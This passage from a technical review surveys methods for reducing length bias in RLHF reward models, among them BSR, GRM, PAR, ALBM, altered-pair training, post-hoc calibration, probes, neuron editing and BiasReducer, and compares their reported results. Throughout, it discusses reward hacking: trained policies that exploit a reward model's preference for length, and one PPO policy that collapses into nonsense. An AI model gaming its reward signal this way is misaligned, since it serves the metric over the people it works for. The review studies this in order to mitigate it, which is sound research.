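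Eisenstein and colleagues trained centred reward models on the Reddit summaries, then ran PPO against the average of five of them. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. All five models rewarded length, so averaging them did not help. Centring did not prevent the increase, but without an uncentred comparison, the experiment can't rule out that it had some effect.

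*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that handle images as well as text, tested centring weights of up to 0.1. It also tested dividing the reward by the logarithm of the answer's length, which did not improve performance. Its default recipe uses neither. When two answers have the same score, division favours the shorter one if the score is positive and the longer one if it is negative. For answers of 200 and 100 tokens, scores of 2 become 0.38 and 0.43, while scores of −2 become −0.38 and −0.43. Centred rewards are often negative, so combining the two techniques would often favour longer answers.

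### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalise the average reward of a whole batch. Their aim is to prevent over-optimisation of the reward model, in which it keeps improving on data like its training set but not on new prompts or answers. They trace the problem to the hidden state h, the vector that represents the prompt and answer inside the model. The score is the product of h and a weight vector w:

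r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the norms (magnitudes) of the vectors, and ψ is the angle between them. In Hong and colleagues' training runs, ‖w‖ stayed close to 1, so the model widened its score gaps by changing the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers kept growing and became more uneven across pairs. They argue that widely spread norms make the model overconfident and its scores unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

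Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds the squared average of the rewards in a batch of |B| pairs:

loss = −log σ(Δr) + λ[(1/(2|B|)) Σ(chosen score + rejected score)]²

This formula pushes every score in the batch in the same direction by the same amount. Rewards of 10 and −10 average to zero, so they incur no penalty. However, the paper's gradient is proportional to each answer's own reward, which matches a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards. That penalty would be 100 in this example, and it would shrink extreme scores, as the paper says BSR does. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which version the code uses.

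To test reward models on unfamiliar data, the researchers used ArmoRM, another reward model, in place of human judges. They trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from 17 language models, then had the reward models rank sets of four answers. The table shows how closely their rankings matched ArmoRM's, measured by Kendall's τ, for the ordinary loss and for BSR.

| Reward model | New prompts | Answers from new models | Both new |
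|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

The gains are modest, and close to zero for the smaller Qwen model. The evidence for the diagnosis is mixed. One loss also pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should spread the norms further. It did worse than the ordinary loss in every test. But dividing each score gap by the size of the pair's scores, which removes the effect of scale, did worst.

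Hong and colleagues then trained Llama reward models with 8 billion parameters on Skywork's preference data and compared them with Skywork's own released model. On RM-Bench, where the faulty answers in hard comparisons have the more elaborate style, the accuracies were:

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
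| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons fell from 40.6 to 26.2 points. Skywork's model came from a different training run, which may explain part of the drop. But the gap also fell from 39.5 to 26.2 points among the three penalised models as λ rose, so the penalty seems to reduce the preference for elaborate answers.

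The last experiment trained a small Qwen policy against Skywork's model and against the BSR model with λ = 0.001. The results on AlpacaEval were:

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.6% |
| Trained on Skywork's reward | 2,180 | 8.4% |
| Trained on the BSR reward | 1,337 | 9.0% |

The 7 per cent increase in win rate reported in the paper's abstract is relative. The absolute gain is 0.6 points, within the sampling error of about one point. Length control also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues report that changing only the instructed answer length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent. The firmer result is that the BSR policy's answers were 39 per cent shorter than the other trained policy's.

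### How the penalty could shorten answers

A change in the overall level of the rewards can't explain the shorter answers. Hong and colleagues trained the policies with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, so any shift common to both rewards cancelled.

The difference in reward scale is also a poor explanation for the shorter answers. During training, average rewards ranged from about −11 to −5 with Skywork's model and from about −1 to 1 with the BSR model. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the smaller BSR rewards probably gave the policy less incentive to move away from its starting point. That should have kept its answers close to their original length, but they became 40 per cent shorter.

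The reward model more likely came to rely on different features. Suppose typical answer length varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and answers to the same prompt vary around that length with a standard deviation of 100. If the average reward is zero, a bonus of k per token adds k²(200² + 100²) = 50,000k² to the average squared reward. Four-fifths of this comes from differences between prompts, which don't help predict preferences. A quality feature that varies only within prompts doesn't add this between-prompt part, so a penalty on squared rewards would tend to shrink the length bonus more. The model could remove the between-prompt part by subtracting each prompt's typical length, but it would have to learn to do that.

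This explanation depends on the penalty applying to individual scores or very small batches. Under BSR's printed formula, with the 128 pairs per batch that Hong and colleagues used, most of the variation averages out and the penalty on the bonus is only about 350k². With a single pair per batch, the formula becomes the reward-centring penalty at a quarter of its weight, and the penalty on the bonus is 45,000k². But Eisenstein and colleagues' centred reward models still doubled the length of summaries, so centring does not reliably discourage length.

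Hong and colleagues' evidence is consistent with a change in features. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the hidden states occupy. On the training data it was 33.5 for the BSR model and 23.3 for Skywork's, but on RM-Bench the two were almost equal. Neither this result nor the RM-Bench accuracies isolate length. The shortening could even be overcorrection, since Fein and colleagues found that several Skywork models already penalised verbose correct solutions. To settle this, a developer could train reward models with and without the penalty under the same settings, then compare how each scores short and long correct answers to the same prompt.

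### Preserving the ability to generate text

A reward model usually replaces a language model's output layer with a new one that starts from random weights. Early training can then distort useful features in the hidden states. To prevent this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer alongside the new one and train both from the same hidden states. Their method is called GRM:

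loss = (1 − α)(−log σ(Δr)) + α · text-generation loss

The paper tests three text-generation losses, two of them based on DPO. The simplest, −log σ(β log π(chosen)), raises the probability of the chosen answer and gave the most stable results. The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs.

| Test data | 400,000 pairs: ordinary → GRM | 40,000 pairs: ordinary → GRM |
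|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same source | 72.1% → 73.2% | 68.8% → 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4% → 79.8% | 70.3% → 78.7% |
| MT-Bench human judgements | 71.2% → 73.4% | 69.1% → 73.0% |

GRM's gains were larger on unfamiliar data and with fewer training pairs. Adding a margin to the ordinary loss was less reliable. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs, the margin lowered the average RewardBench score from 68.2 to 62.8, while GRM raised it to 78.4.

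GRM also reduced over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues selected the best of up to 405 answers with their 7-billion-parameter reward models, then scored their selections with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. The gold score rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the ordinary model. With PPO, the gold score soon began to fall under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under GRM. GRM's advantage persisted when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels.

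These experiments don't measure answer length, and the gold model could favour long answers too. The loss gives no particular reason to expect a smaller length bias. A language model has to keep some track of an answer's length so far to predict where it ends, so preserving its ability to generate text may also preserve information about length. The GRM model that Shinoda and colleagues tested did far worse on hard RM-Bench comparisons than on easy ones, so better accuracy on unfamiliar data had not removed its preference for elaborate answers.

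### Bounding the reward during reinforcement learning

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and change the reward that reaches the policy. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the policy's answer with M answers from the reference policy to the same prompt:

reward for training = (1/M) Σ σ(r − reference answer's score)

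PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's answer would beat a reference answer, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose length adds 0.2 to the original score. If the policy's answer would otherwise score the same as the reference, this raises the training reward by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.55. If the policy's answer already scores 4 points higher, the same bonus adds only 0.003. The incentives to lengthen answers and to improve them therefore both fade as the policy's lead grows. PAR never changes the ranking of answers to a prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-N.

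Fu and colleagues ran PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and DeepSeek-V3 judged its answers against those of the starting model. The table compares the policy after one pass through the data with the best version saved during training.

| Method | Final controlled win rate | Final average length | Controlled win rate of best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 50.0% |
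| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 69.0% |
| Penalty on squared rewards | 0.0% | 1,868 | 69.4% |
| Rescaling by lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% | 1,159 | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 69.4% |

PAR prevented a collapse, but its policy was no better than one from ordinary PPO stopped before it collapsed. The collapse went beyond wordiness. When asked for help with a presentation on chip design, the ordinary PPO policy wrote nonsense about mosaics and celestial gardens. Training ODIN's quality head to ignore length doesn't stop it from rewarding nonsense. The failed penalty on squared rewards is the same kind that Hong and colleagues' printed gradient implies, so their good results may not carry over to other settings.

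The lengths in the table reflect an explicit length penalty as well as bounding. Before applying PAR or the other reward transformations, Fu and colleagues' algorithm subtracts 0.01 for each token beyond 300, so a 600-token answer loses 3 points. The case for the sigmoid depends on the experiments. Fu and colleagues also give a proof that it minimises the variance of the policy's gradient, but a flatter curve such as σ(z/2) gives a lower value on the measure the proof uses, the average of f(z)² for a normally distributed z.

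PAR remained stable over a second pass through the data, during which the rescaling method failed. But PAR's win rate fell late in training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogues. Its advantage was slight with GRPO, perhaps because GRPO's own rescaling can restore much of the difference that the sigmoid flattened.

### When to start with a general penalty

A general penalty is a sensible first choice when an audit has not identified the shortcut. It is also a sensible first choice when preference data are scarce or noisy, which is where GRM's results are strongest. It suits a developer who expects several shortcuts, because correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others, as Lamparth and colleagues argue. PAR is useful for long PPO runs when the developer can't reliably tell when to stop. If the audit has found that the reward model gives longer answers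 higher rewards when quality is equal, a length margin or correlation penalty addresses this more directly.

None of these general methods specifies how much length should affect the reward. GRM can leave a strong preference for elaborate answers in place, and BSR can shorten answers by 40 per cent but may remove useful detail along with the padding. Overall accuracy can't be used to choose the penalty's strength, λ, because it stayed near 70 per cent on RM-Bench at every value. As with a length margin's α, the developer has to test values of λ on pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

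## Prompt-dependent rewards, altered pairs and corrections after training

Margins and penalties rely on the preference pairs a developer already has, and the developer can't tell from those pairs how much of the annotators' preference for longer answers is justified. Other methods use more information. Some use the prompt to set how much length should count, and others add rewritten answers that change the length but keep the content. A developer can also correct a trained reward model without retraining it, by studying its scores or internal states.

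### Prompts that call for long answers

A request to explain a topic to a beginner usually needs a longer answer than a question that can be answered in one line. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that corrections which treat all prompts alike remove too much reward for length. They trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on the WebGPT comparisons, and tested their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), alongside an ordinary model and two existing corrections. One of these, used earlier by Singhal and colleagues, balances the length differences in the training data, and the other is ODIN, which uses two heads.

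| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the chosen answer is longer | Errors when it is shorter | Scores the longer answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

The values in the last column follow from the error rates if the chosen answer is longer in about 59 per cent of test pairs, the share implied by the ordinary model's figures.

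Balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy by three to four points and more than doubled the errors on pairs that Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive". The label means only that annotators chose the longer answer, and nobody classified the prompts by what they required. It therefore includes pairs in which padding impressed an annotator, where a good correction should favour the shorter answer. The balanced and ODIN models were close to neutral between longer and shorter answers, which is overcorrection only if the longer WebGPT answers are better on average. Hu and colleagues' experiments with added detail make that likely, but the error rates can't show by how much.

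ALBM keeps ODIN's quality head r_Q and length head r_L, and adds a third head that reads the prompt x and returns a weight w(x):

reward = r_Q + w(x) · r_L

Suppose the longer of two answers scores 0.2 lower on quality and 0.5 higher on length. If w(x) is 0.8, its combined reward is 0.2 higher than the shorter answer's. If w(x) is 0.1, its combined reward is 0.15 lower. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the combined reward and to each of the two answer heads separately, along with ODIN's correlation and orthogonality terms. Unlike ODIN, ALBM keeps using its length head after training. ALBM takes 0.75 per cent longer to score an answer than an ordinary reward model does.

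To test whether the weight varies sensibly, the researchers used data on four topics, including academic and legal advice. They measured each model's accuracy after lengthening the chosen answers and shortening the rejected ones, then after doing the reverse. The difference between the two accuracies shows how much a model relies on length. Across the topics, this difference followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely for ALBM than for the ordinary model or ODIN.

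This is evidence that w(x) tracks the annotators' judgments, which may be biased. ALBM learns a separate value of u + b for each kind of prompt, where u is the improvement in quality per token and b is the annotators' bias, as in the notation for the length margin. If padding impresses annotators more on open-ended questions, w(x) will be too high for those questions.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the data. ALBM was more accurate than balancing and ODIN in all four further tests, but it beat the ordinary model only on Anthropic's dialogues (65.1 against 63.4 per cent). It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on technical answers (59.1 against 60.7 per cent) and when training started from Llama 3 8B or Vicuna-13B.

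PPO lengthened answers by 32 per cent with the ordinary reward, 15 per cent with ALBM and 4 per cent with ODIN, while the balanced model's policy wrote answers 37 per cent shorter than the starting model's. When GPT-4o compared ALBM's policy with the ordinary one, it preferred ALBM's in 37 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28 per cent. ODIN's policy won 28 per cent of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31 per cent. The results for each half of the test are all even percentages, which suggests that each half had 50 prompts. If so, ALBM's lead is nine comparisons out of 100, little more than one standard error.

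### Learning from explicit length instructions

Some prompts specify a length, and an ordinary reward model may ignore it. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, built test pairs in which both answers suited the prompt but only one met a stated word limit. Their ordinary reward models did no better than chance on these pairs.

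They also replaced the prompts in a standard test set with the words "empty prompt", or with prompts from other pairs. Nearly all the models still picked the chosen answer more than 60 per cent of the time, close to their original accuracy, and ranked the two answers the same way as before in over 85 per cent of pairs. The chosen answer was the longer one in 59.8 per cent of the pairs, so length could account for much of this. But a clear, well-informed answer can often be recognised without the question, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

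Their response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model holds the answer fixed and compares two prompts. As Cai and colleagues set it out, training adds two kinds of comparison to the original preference pairs. Take a chosen answer y_c of 200 words, and let x₁ be the original prompt x with an added limit of 100 words. The answer breaks the limit, so it should score higher with x than with x₁. Then take a rejected answer y_r of 200 words, and let x₂ be the prompt with a limit of 250 words. This answer meets the limit, so it should score higher with x₂ than with x:

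added loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x₁, y_c)) − log σ(r(x₂, y_r) − r(x, y_r))

With only the first comparison, a model could lower every score whenever the prompt mentions length. The second comparison rules this out. The developer doesn't need another language model to construct the prompts, only to count words and write a limit.

The added loss does not by itself penalise a length bias. If the reward model gives 0.002 per token, a 200-token answer gains 0.4 under either prompt, and the gain cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The original preference pairs still encourage this bonus, so a flexible enough model could learn to reward answers that meet word limits and keep its whole length bias on prompts without them. Any reduction in the bias has to come from how the network learns. Once it represents length to compare it with an instruction, it may rely less on length as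 a sign of quality.

The experiments suggest that this happens. To test quality apart from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen answer longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning similar. Most ordinary reward models scored no more than 60 per cent on these pairs. The response-conditioned models did better than the ordinary models and ODIN across several model families and sizes. A DPO version also won more quality comparisons than the other methods tested, while producing shorter answers.

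### What rewritten answers can identify

Setting α in a length margin requires an estimate of the length bias b, but ordinary preference pairs give only the sum u + b, where u is the part of the length effect that reflects quality. Suppose a regression on such pairs gives a sum of 0.006 per token. Annotators then compare some answers with copies that contain 100 extra tokens of harmless filler, and 60 per cent pick the longer copy. The filler adds no quality, so the log odds of that choice, ln(0.6/0.4) or 0.41, come from bias alone. This makes b about 0.004 per token and leaves about 0.002 for u. An α of 0.004 would then remove the bias and keep u.

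A developer can apply the same idea to a reward model without annotators. If two answers have the same content and differ only in length, any difference in their scores is length bias.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use altered pairs for both diagnosis and training. They generate two kinds of rewritten answer:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Typical edits |
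|---|---|---|---|
| Content-fixed | Length | Meaning | Adding or cutting filler, repeating or removing sentences, paraphrasing |
| Length-fixed | Content | Approximate length | Removing details, substituting information, making figurative phrases literal |

They divide answers into five length groups, from very short to very long, and treat answers in the same group as equally long. A classifier checks whether a rewritten answer keeps the original meaning.

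Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The researchers produce several versions of A at B's length and of B at A's length, then check whether the model still prefers A's content. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they diagnose length bias. They then add a training pair of B and the shortened A, with B marked as chosen. They also pair A with a version of similar length but poorer content, with A marked as chosen.

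Kim and colleagues report that the method reduces length bias in the rewards, and that policies trained on those rewards write more concise answers that focus more on content. Unlike a margin, the method adds comparisons that are rare in natural data, where longer answers usually also differ in content.

The new labels depend on the reward model's own predictions. Kim and colleagues assume that when two answers are about equally long, any preference reflects their content. However, the model could be responding to formatting, or be wrong. If annotators chose A for a good reason that the model can't detect, the procedure replaces a correct preference with a mistaken one.

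The diagnosis also covers only one kind of error. Under its rules, a preference for the longer of two answers with the same content counts as length bias, while a preference for the shorter counts as implausible. Recent reward models can also penalise verbosity, so an auditor should count reversals in both directions.

### How rewriting can spoil the pairs

Rewriting an answer to change its length usually changes other things too. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score per token, and a rewrite removes 100 tokens. The score should fall by 0.2. If the rewrite also drops a useful detail that rightly added 0.3, the score falls by 0.5, and the length bias appears to be two and a half times its true size. A correction based on this estimate will be too large.

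Shortening an answer can also reverse a label if it removes content. Suppose A is a correct proof of 300 tokens and B is a flawed one of 200. If shortening A removes a necessary step, the reward model may switch to B. Kim and colleagues treat the shortened answer as equal in content to A, so they would conclude that B is better than A and that length explained the original preference. Their classifier should detect some of these cases, but only if it classifies the loss of one necessary line as a change in content.

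Language models also leave traces of their own style when they rewrite. In both kinds of training pair described above, the rewritten answer is the rejected one, so the reward model could rank the pairs correctly by giving lower scores to phrases and sentence patterns that the rewriting model uses often, without learning anything about length. Rewriting both answers in a pair would make this harder, as would adding pairs in which the rewritten answer is the preferred one.

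According to Kim and colleagues, RRM, a method for training robust reward models, adds variations in length to the preference data but does not change length while holding content fixed. Liu and colleagues, who developed BiasReducer, trained five finished reward models further, once with a procedure based on RRM and once with their own altered pairs. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the faulty answer has the more elaborate style, the RRM-based procedure raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 56.8 per cent. The altered pairs raised it to 54.5 per cent and made one of the five models slightly worse. Liu and colleagues class Crome with RRM as a method that changes how the reward model is trained, so it too takes more resources than correcting a finished model.

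### Subtracting a fitted length curve

The simplest way to correct a finished reward model is to subtract a fixed amount per token from its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the amount from the scores themselves and let it vary with length. They assume that

reward = calibrated reward + b(length)

where b is an unknown curve. To estimate it at, say, 1,000 characters, they use local regression. The procedure takes the scored answers closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a straight line through their rewards. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Doing this at every length produces a smooth curve, which they subtract.

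Suppose the curve is 1.2 at 1,000 characters and 0.8 at 600. Subtracting it lowers the score of a 1,000-character answer from 1.5 to 0.3 and that of a 600-character answer from 1.3 to 0.5, so the shorter answer wins. The method needs no preference labels, and a few hundred scored answers are enough to fit the curve. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on a single processor.

With Huang and colleagues' regression, the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length across 33 reward models on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character reduced it only to 0.21, because reward models differ in scale and in how strongly they favour length. Applying the regression on top of the fixed penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, and no model lost more than about a point.

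The calibrated scores were also harder to game. The researchers used reward models to compare language models on AlpacaEval, asked some of the language models to be concise or verbose, and measured how much the win rates varied as a result. For the reward model FsfairX, the variation was 20.2 per cent with the fixed penalty and 10.1 per cent with the regression.

The method assumes that longer and shorter answers have the same true quality on average, whatever their lengths. Where longer answers are better on average, it removes the reward they deserve for quality along with the length bias, as full decorrelation does.

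The curve also pools answers to different prompts, so it reflects harmless differences in reward between prompts as well as length bias. Subtracting it can penalise the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which would explain why the correction left more length dependence within prompts in Fein and colleagues' test.

Pooling may also explain why the regression overcorrected FsfairX on RM-Bench in tests by Shinoda and colleagues. RM-Bench presents correct and faulty answers in the same three styles, so quality should be nearly unrelated to length within each prompt. On RewardBench, the regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7 to 90.1 per cent. Accuracy rose sharply where the chosen answer was shorter and fell slightly where it was longer.

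### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. The hidden state h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, and the reward head turns it into a score. Using their mathematics problems, they average the hidden states of verbose correct solutions and subtract the average for concise correct ones. They scale the result to length one and call it a probe, p. Since both sets of solutions are correct, the probe should point in the direction of verbosity, not correctness. They then remove the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

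corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Suppose the state has two numbers, the reward is their sum, and p points along the second. A long answer with the state (3, 2) scores 5, and a short one with (4, 0.5) scores 4.5. Setting the second number to zero changes the scores to 3 and 4, so the short answer now scores higher.

When the reward head is linear, with weights w, the same correction replaces w with w − (w · p)p. A developer can make that change once and then score answers with no extra computation.

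The probe greatly reduced DeBERTa's preference for length. On RewardBench 2, whose questions are far more varied than school mathematics, the rank correlation between the model's reward and answer length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Mean accuracy across the five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues conclude that the probe does no significant harm, but their statistical test uses a lenient margin of five percentage points, so a real loss of two or three points could pass it.

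Unlike a length penalty, removing a direction can also correct a model that penalises length too much. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had favoured concise solutions, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. In best-of-N tests, the probe also reduced length dependence within prompts, which Huang and colleagues' calibration had not done.

How well this correction works depends on the examples used to build the probe. The verbose solutions are rewrites, so the probe also captures anything else the rewriting changed, including how fully each step is explained. Fein and colleagues built a new probe for open-ended AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the mathematical one. They also found that some smaller or differently trained models encode a bias in several directions, so removing one direction leaves part of the bias.

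A bias can also share a direction with something useful. When the team tried to remove reward models' tendency to agree with users, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. If a model represents padding and thoroughness in the same direction, the length probe will have the same problem.

### Editing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues use 500 examples from RewardBench to find individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with answer length. When scoring new answers, they fix each of these neurons at its median activity, so that it no longer responds to the answer. They do the same for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. They chose how many neurons to fix for each feature by searching on the same 500 examples. This selected 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM and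 0.085 per cent in FsfairX, most of them in early layers.

Shinoda and colleagues say the method avoids a trade-off between accuracy on pairs with longer chosen answers and accuracy on pairs with shorter ones. For FsfairX, this is mainly because its accuracy changed little. It rose by only 0.1 points on RewardBench pairs with a shorter chosen answer and fell by 0.8 points on hard comparisons in RM-Bench. GRM gained 1.9 points on hard comparisons.

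They then used each corrected reward model to label five answers per prompt, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the best and worst answer for each prompt. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, with and without length control, and average length in characters.

| Correction | GRM: controlled | GRM: raw | GRM: length | FsfairX: controlled | FsfairX: raw | FsfairX: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
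| None | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Fixed length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Local regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Neuron editing | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Neuron editing raised all four win rates by one to four points but left answers about as long as before, so it is a weak correction for length. The fixed penalty produced the highest length-controlled win rates, but with GRM it shortened answers by 28 per cent and lowered the raw win rate by seven points. Local regression changed GRM's policy much less than FsfairX's, as would be expected, because FsfairX favoured longer answers more strongly in these data.

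### BiasReducer

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, edits the weights of the reward head and selects which biases to correct for each dataset. It covers seven features, including length, verbosity, formatting and confidence. First, an encoder learns to represent each feature as one number computed from the hidden state. It uses natural differences between answers to learn how the feature varies, and rewritten answers to learn which direction means more of the feature. A separate term in the encoder's loss absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, to keep the rewriting model's style out of the measurements.

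Next, the method finds the direction C in which hidden states vary together with the feature, and reduces the reward's dependence on it:

new weights = w − λ[(w · C)/(C · C)]C

At λ = 1, the new reward has zero covariance with the encoder's measure of the feature on the training data. Smaller values leave some dependence. For each feature, the method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the available edits by how strongly the reward varies with each feature and by how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking requires answers and their scores but no preference labels. With 100 examples from each part of a dataset, the method made the same selection as with the full data in 89 per cent of trials.

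Combining several edits gave the following average accuracies for five reward models:

| Test | Original | RRM-based training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Arena-StyleConflict consists of human preferences that conflict with style, and the original models did much worse on it than guessing. BiasReducer's gains are large for a method that leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. But models that resist elaborate or biased answers score better on all three tests, so the gains could include some overcorrection. The rule for choosing λ increases that risk because it favours the largest change that ordinary accuracy allows.

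Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies with GRPO. Answers from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but averaged 285 words with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 with the edited reward and 4.29 with the original. A Llama policy also produced shorter answers with the edited reward, 291 words instead of 318, at nearly the same quality. These results make severe overcorrection less likely, at least for the one reward model tested.

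### Data, compute and assumptions

| Method | Extra data | Compute | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss terms** | | | |
| Length margin or correlation penalty | None | One training run per setting | The developer knows how much length should count |
| **Prompt-dependent rewards** | | | |
| ALBM | None | One training run, slightly slower scoring | Annotators reward length correctly for each kind of prompt |
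| Response-conditioned model | Prompts with added word limits | One training run on a larger dataset | Learning to obey length instructions weakens the length shortcut |
| **Altered pairs** | | | |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Several rewrites of each answer | Rewriting, filtering and retraining | Rewrites change only length or only content |
| **Corrections after training** | | | |
| Local regression | A few hundred or more scored answers | Seconds on one processor | Average quality is the same at every length |
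| Probe | Verbose and concise correct answers | One pass over the examples | One direction carries most of the bias and little else |
| Neuron editing | 500 labelled pairs | 100 search trials | A small set of neurons carries the bias |
| BiasReducer | Preference pairs, rewrites and unlabelled answers from the new dataset | Training a small encoder | The encoder separates each feature from quality |
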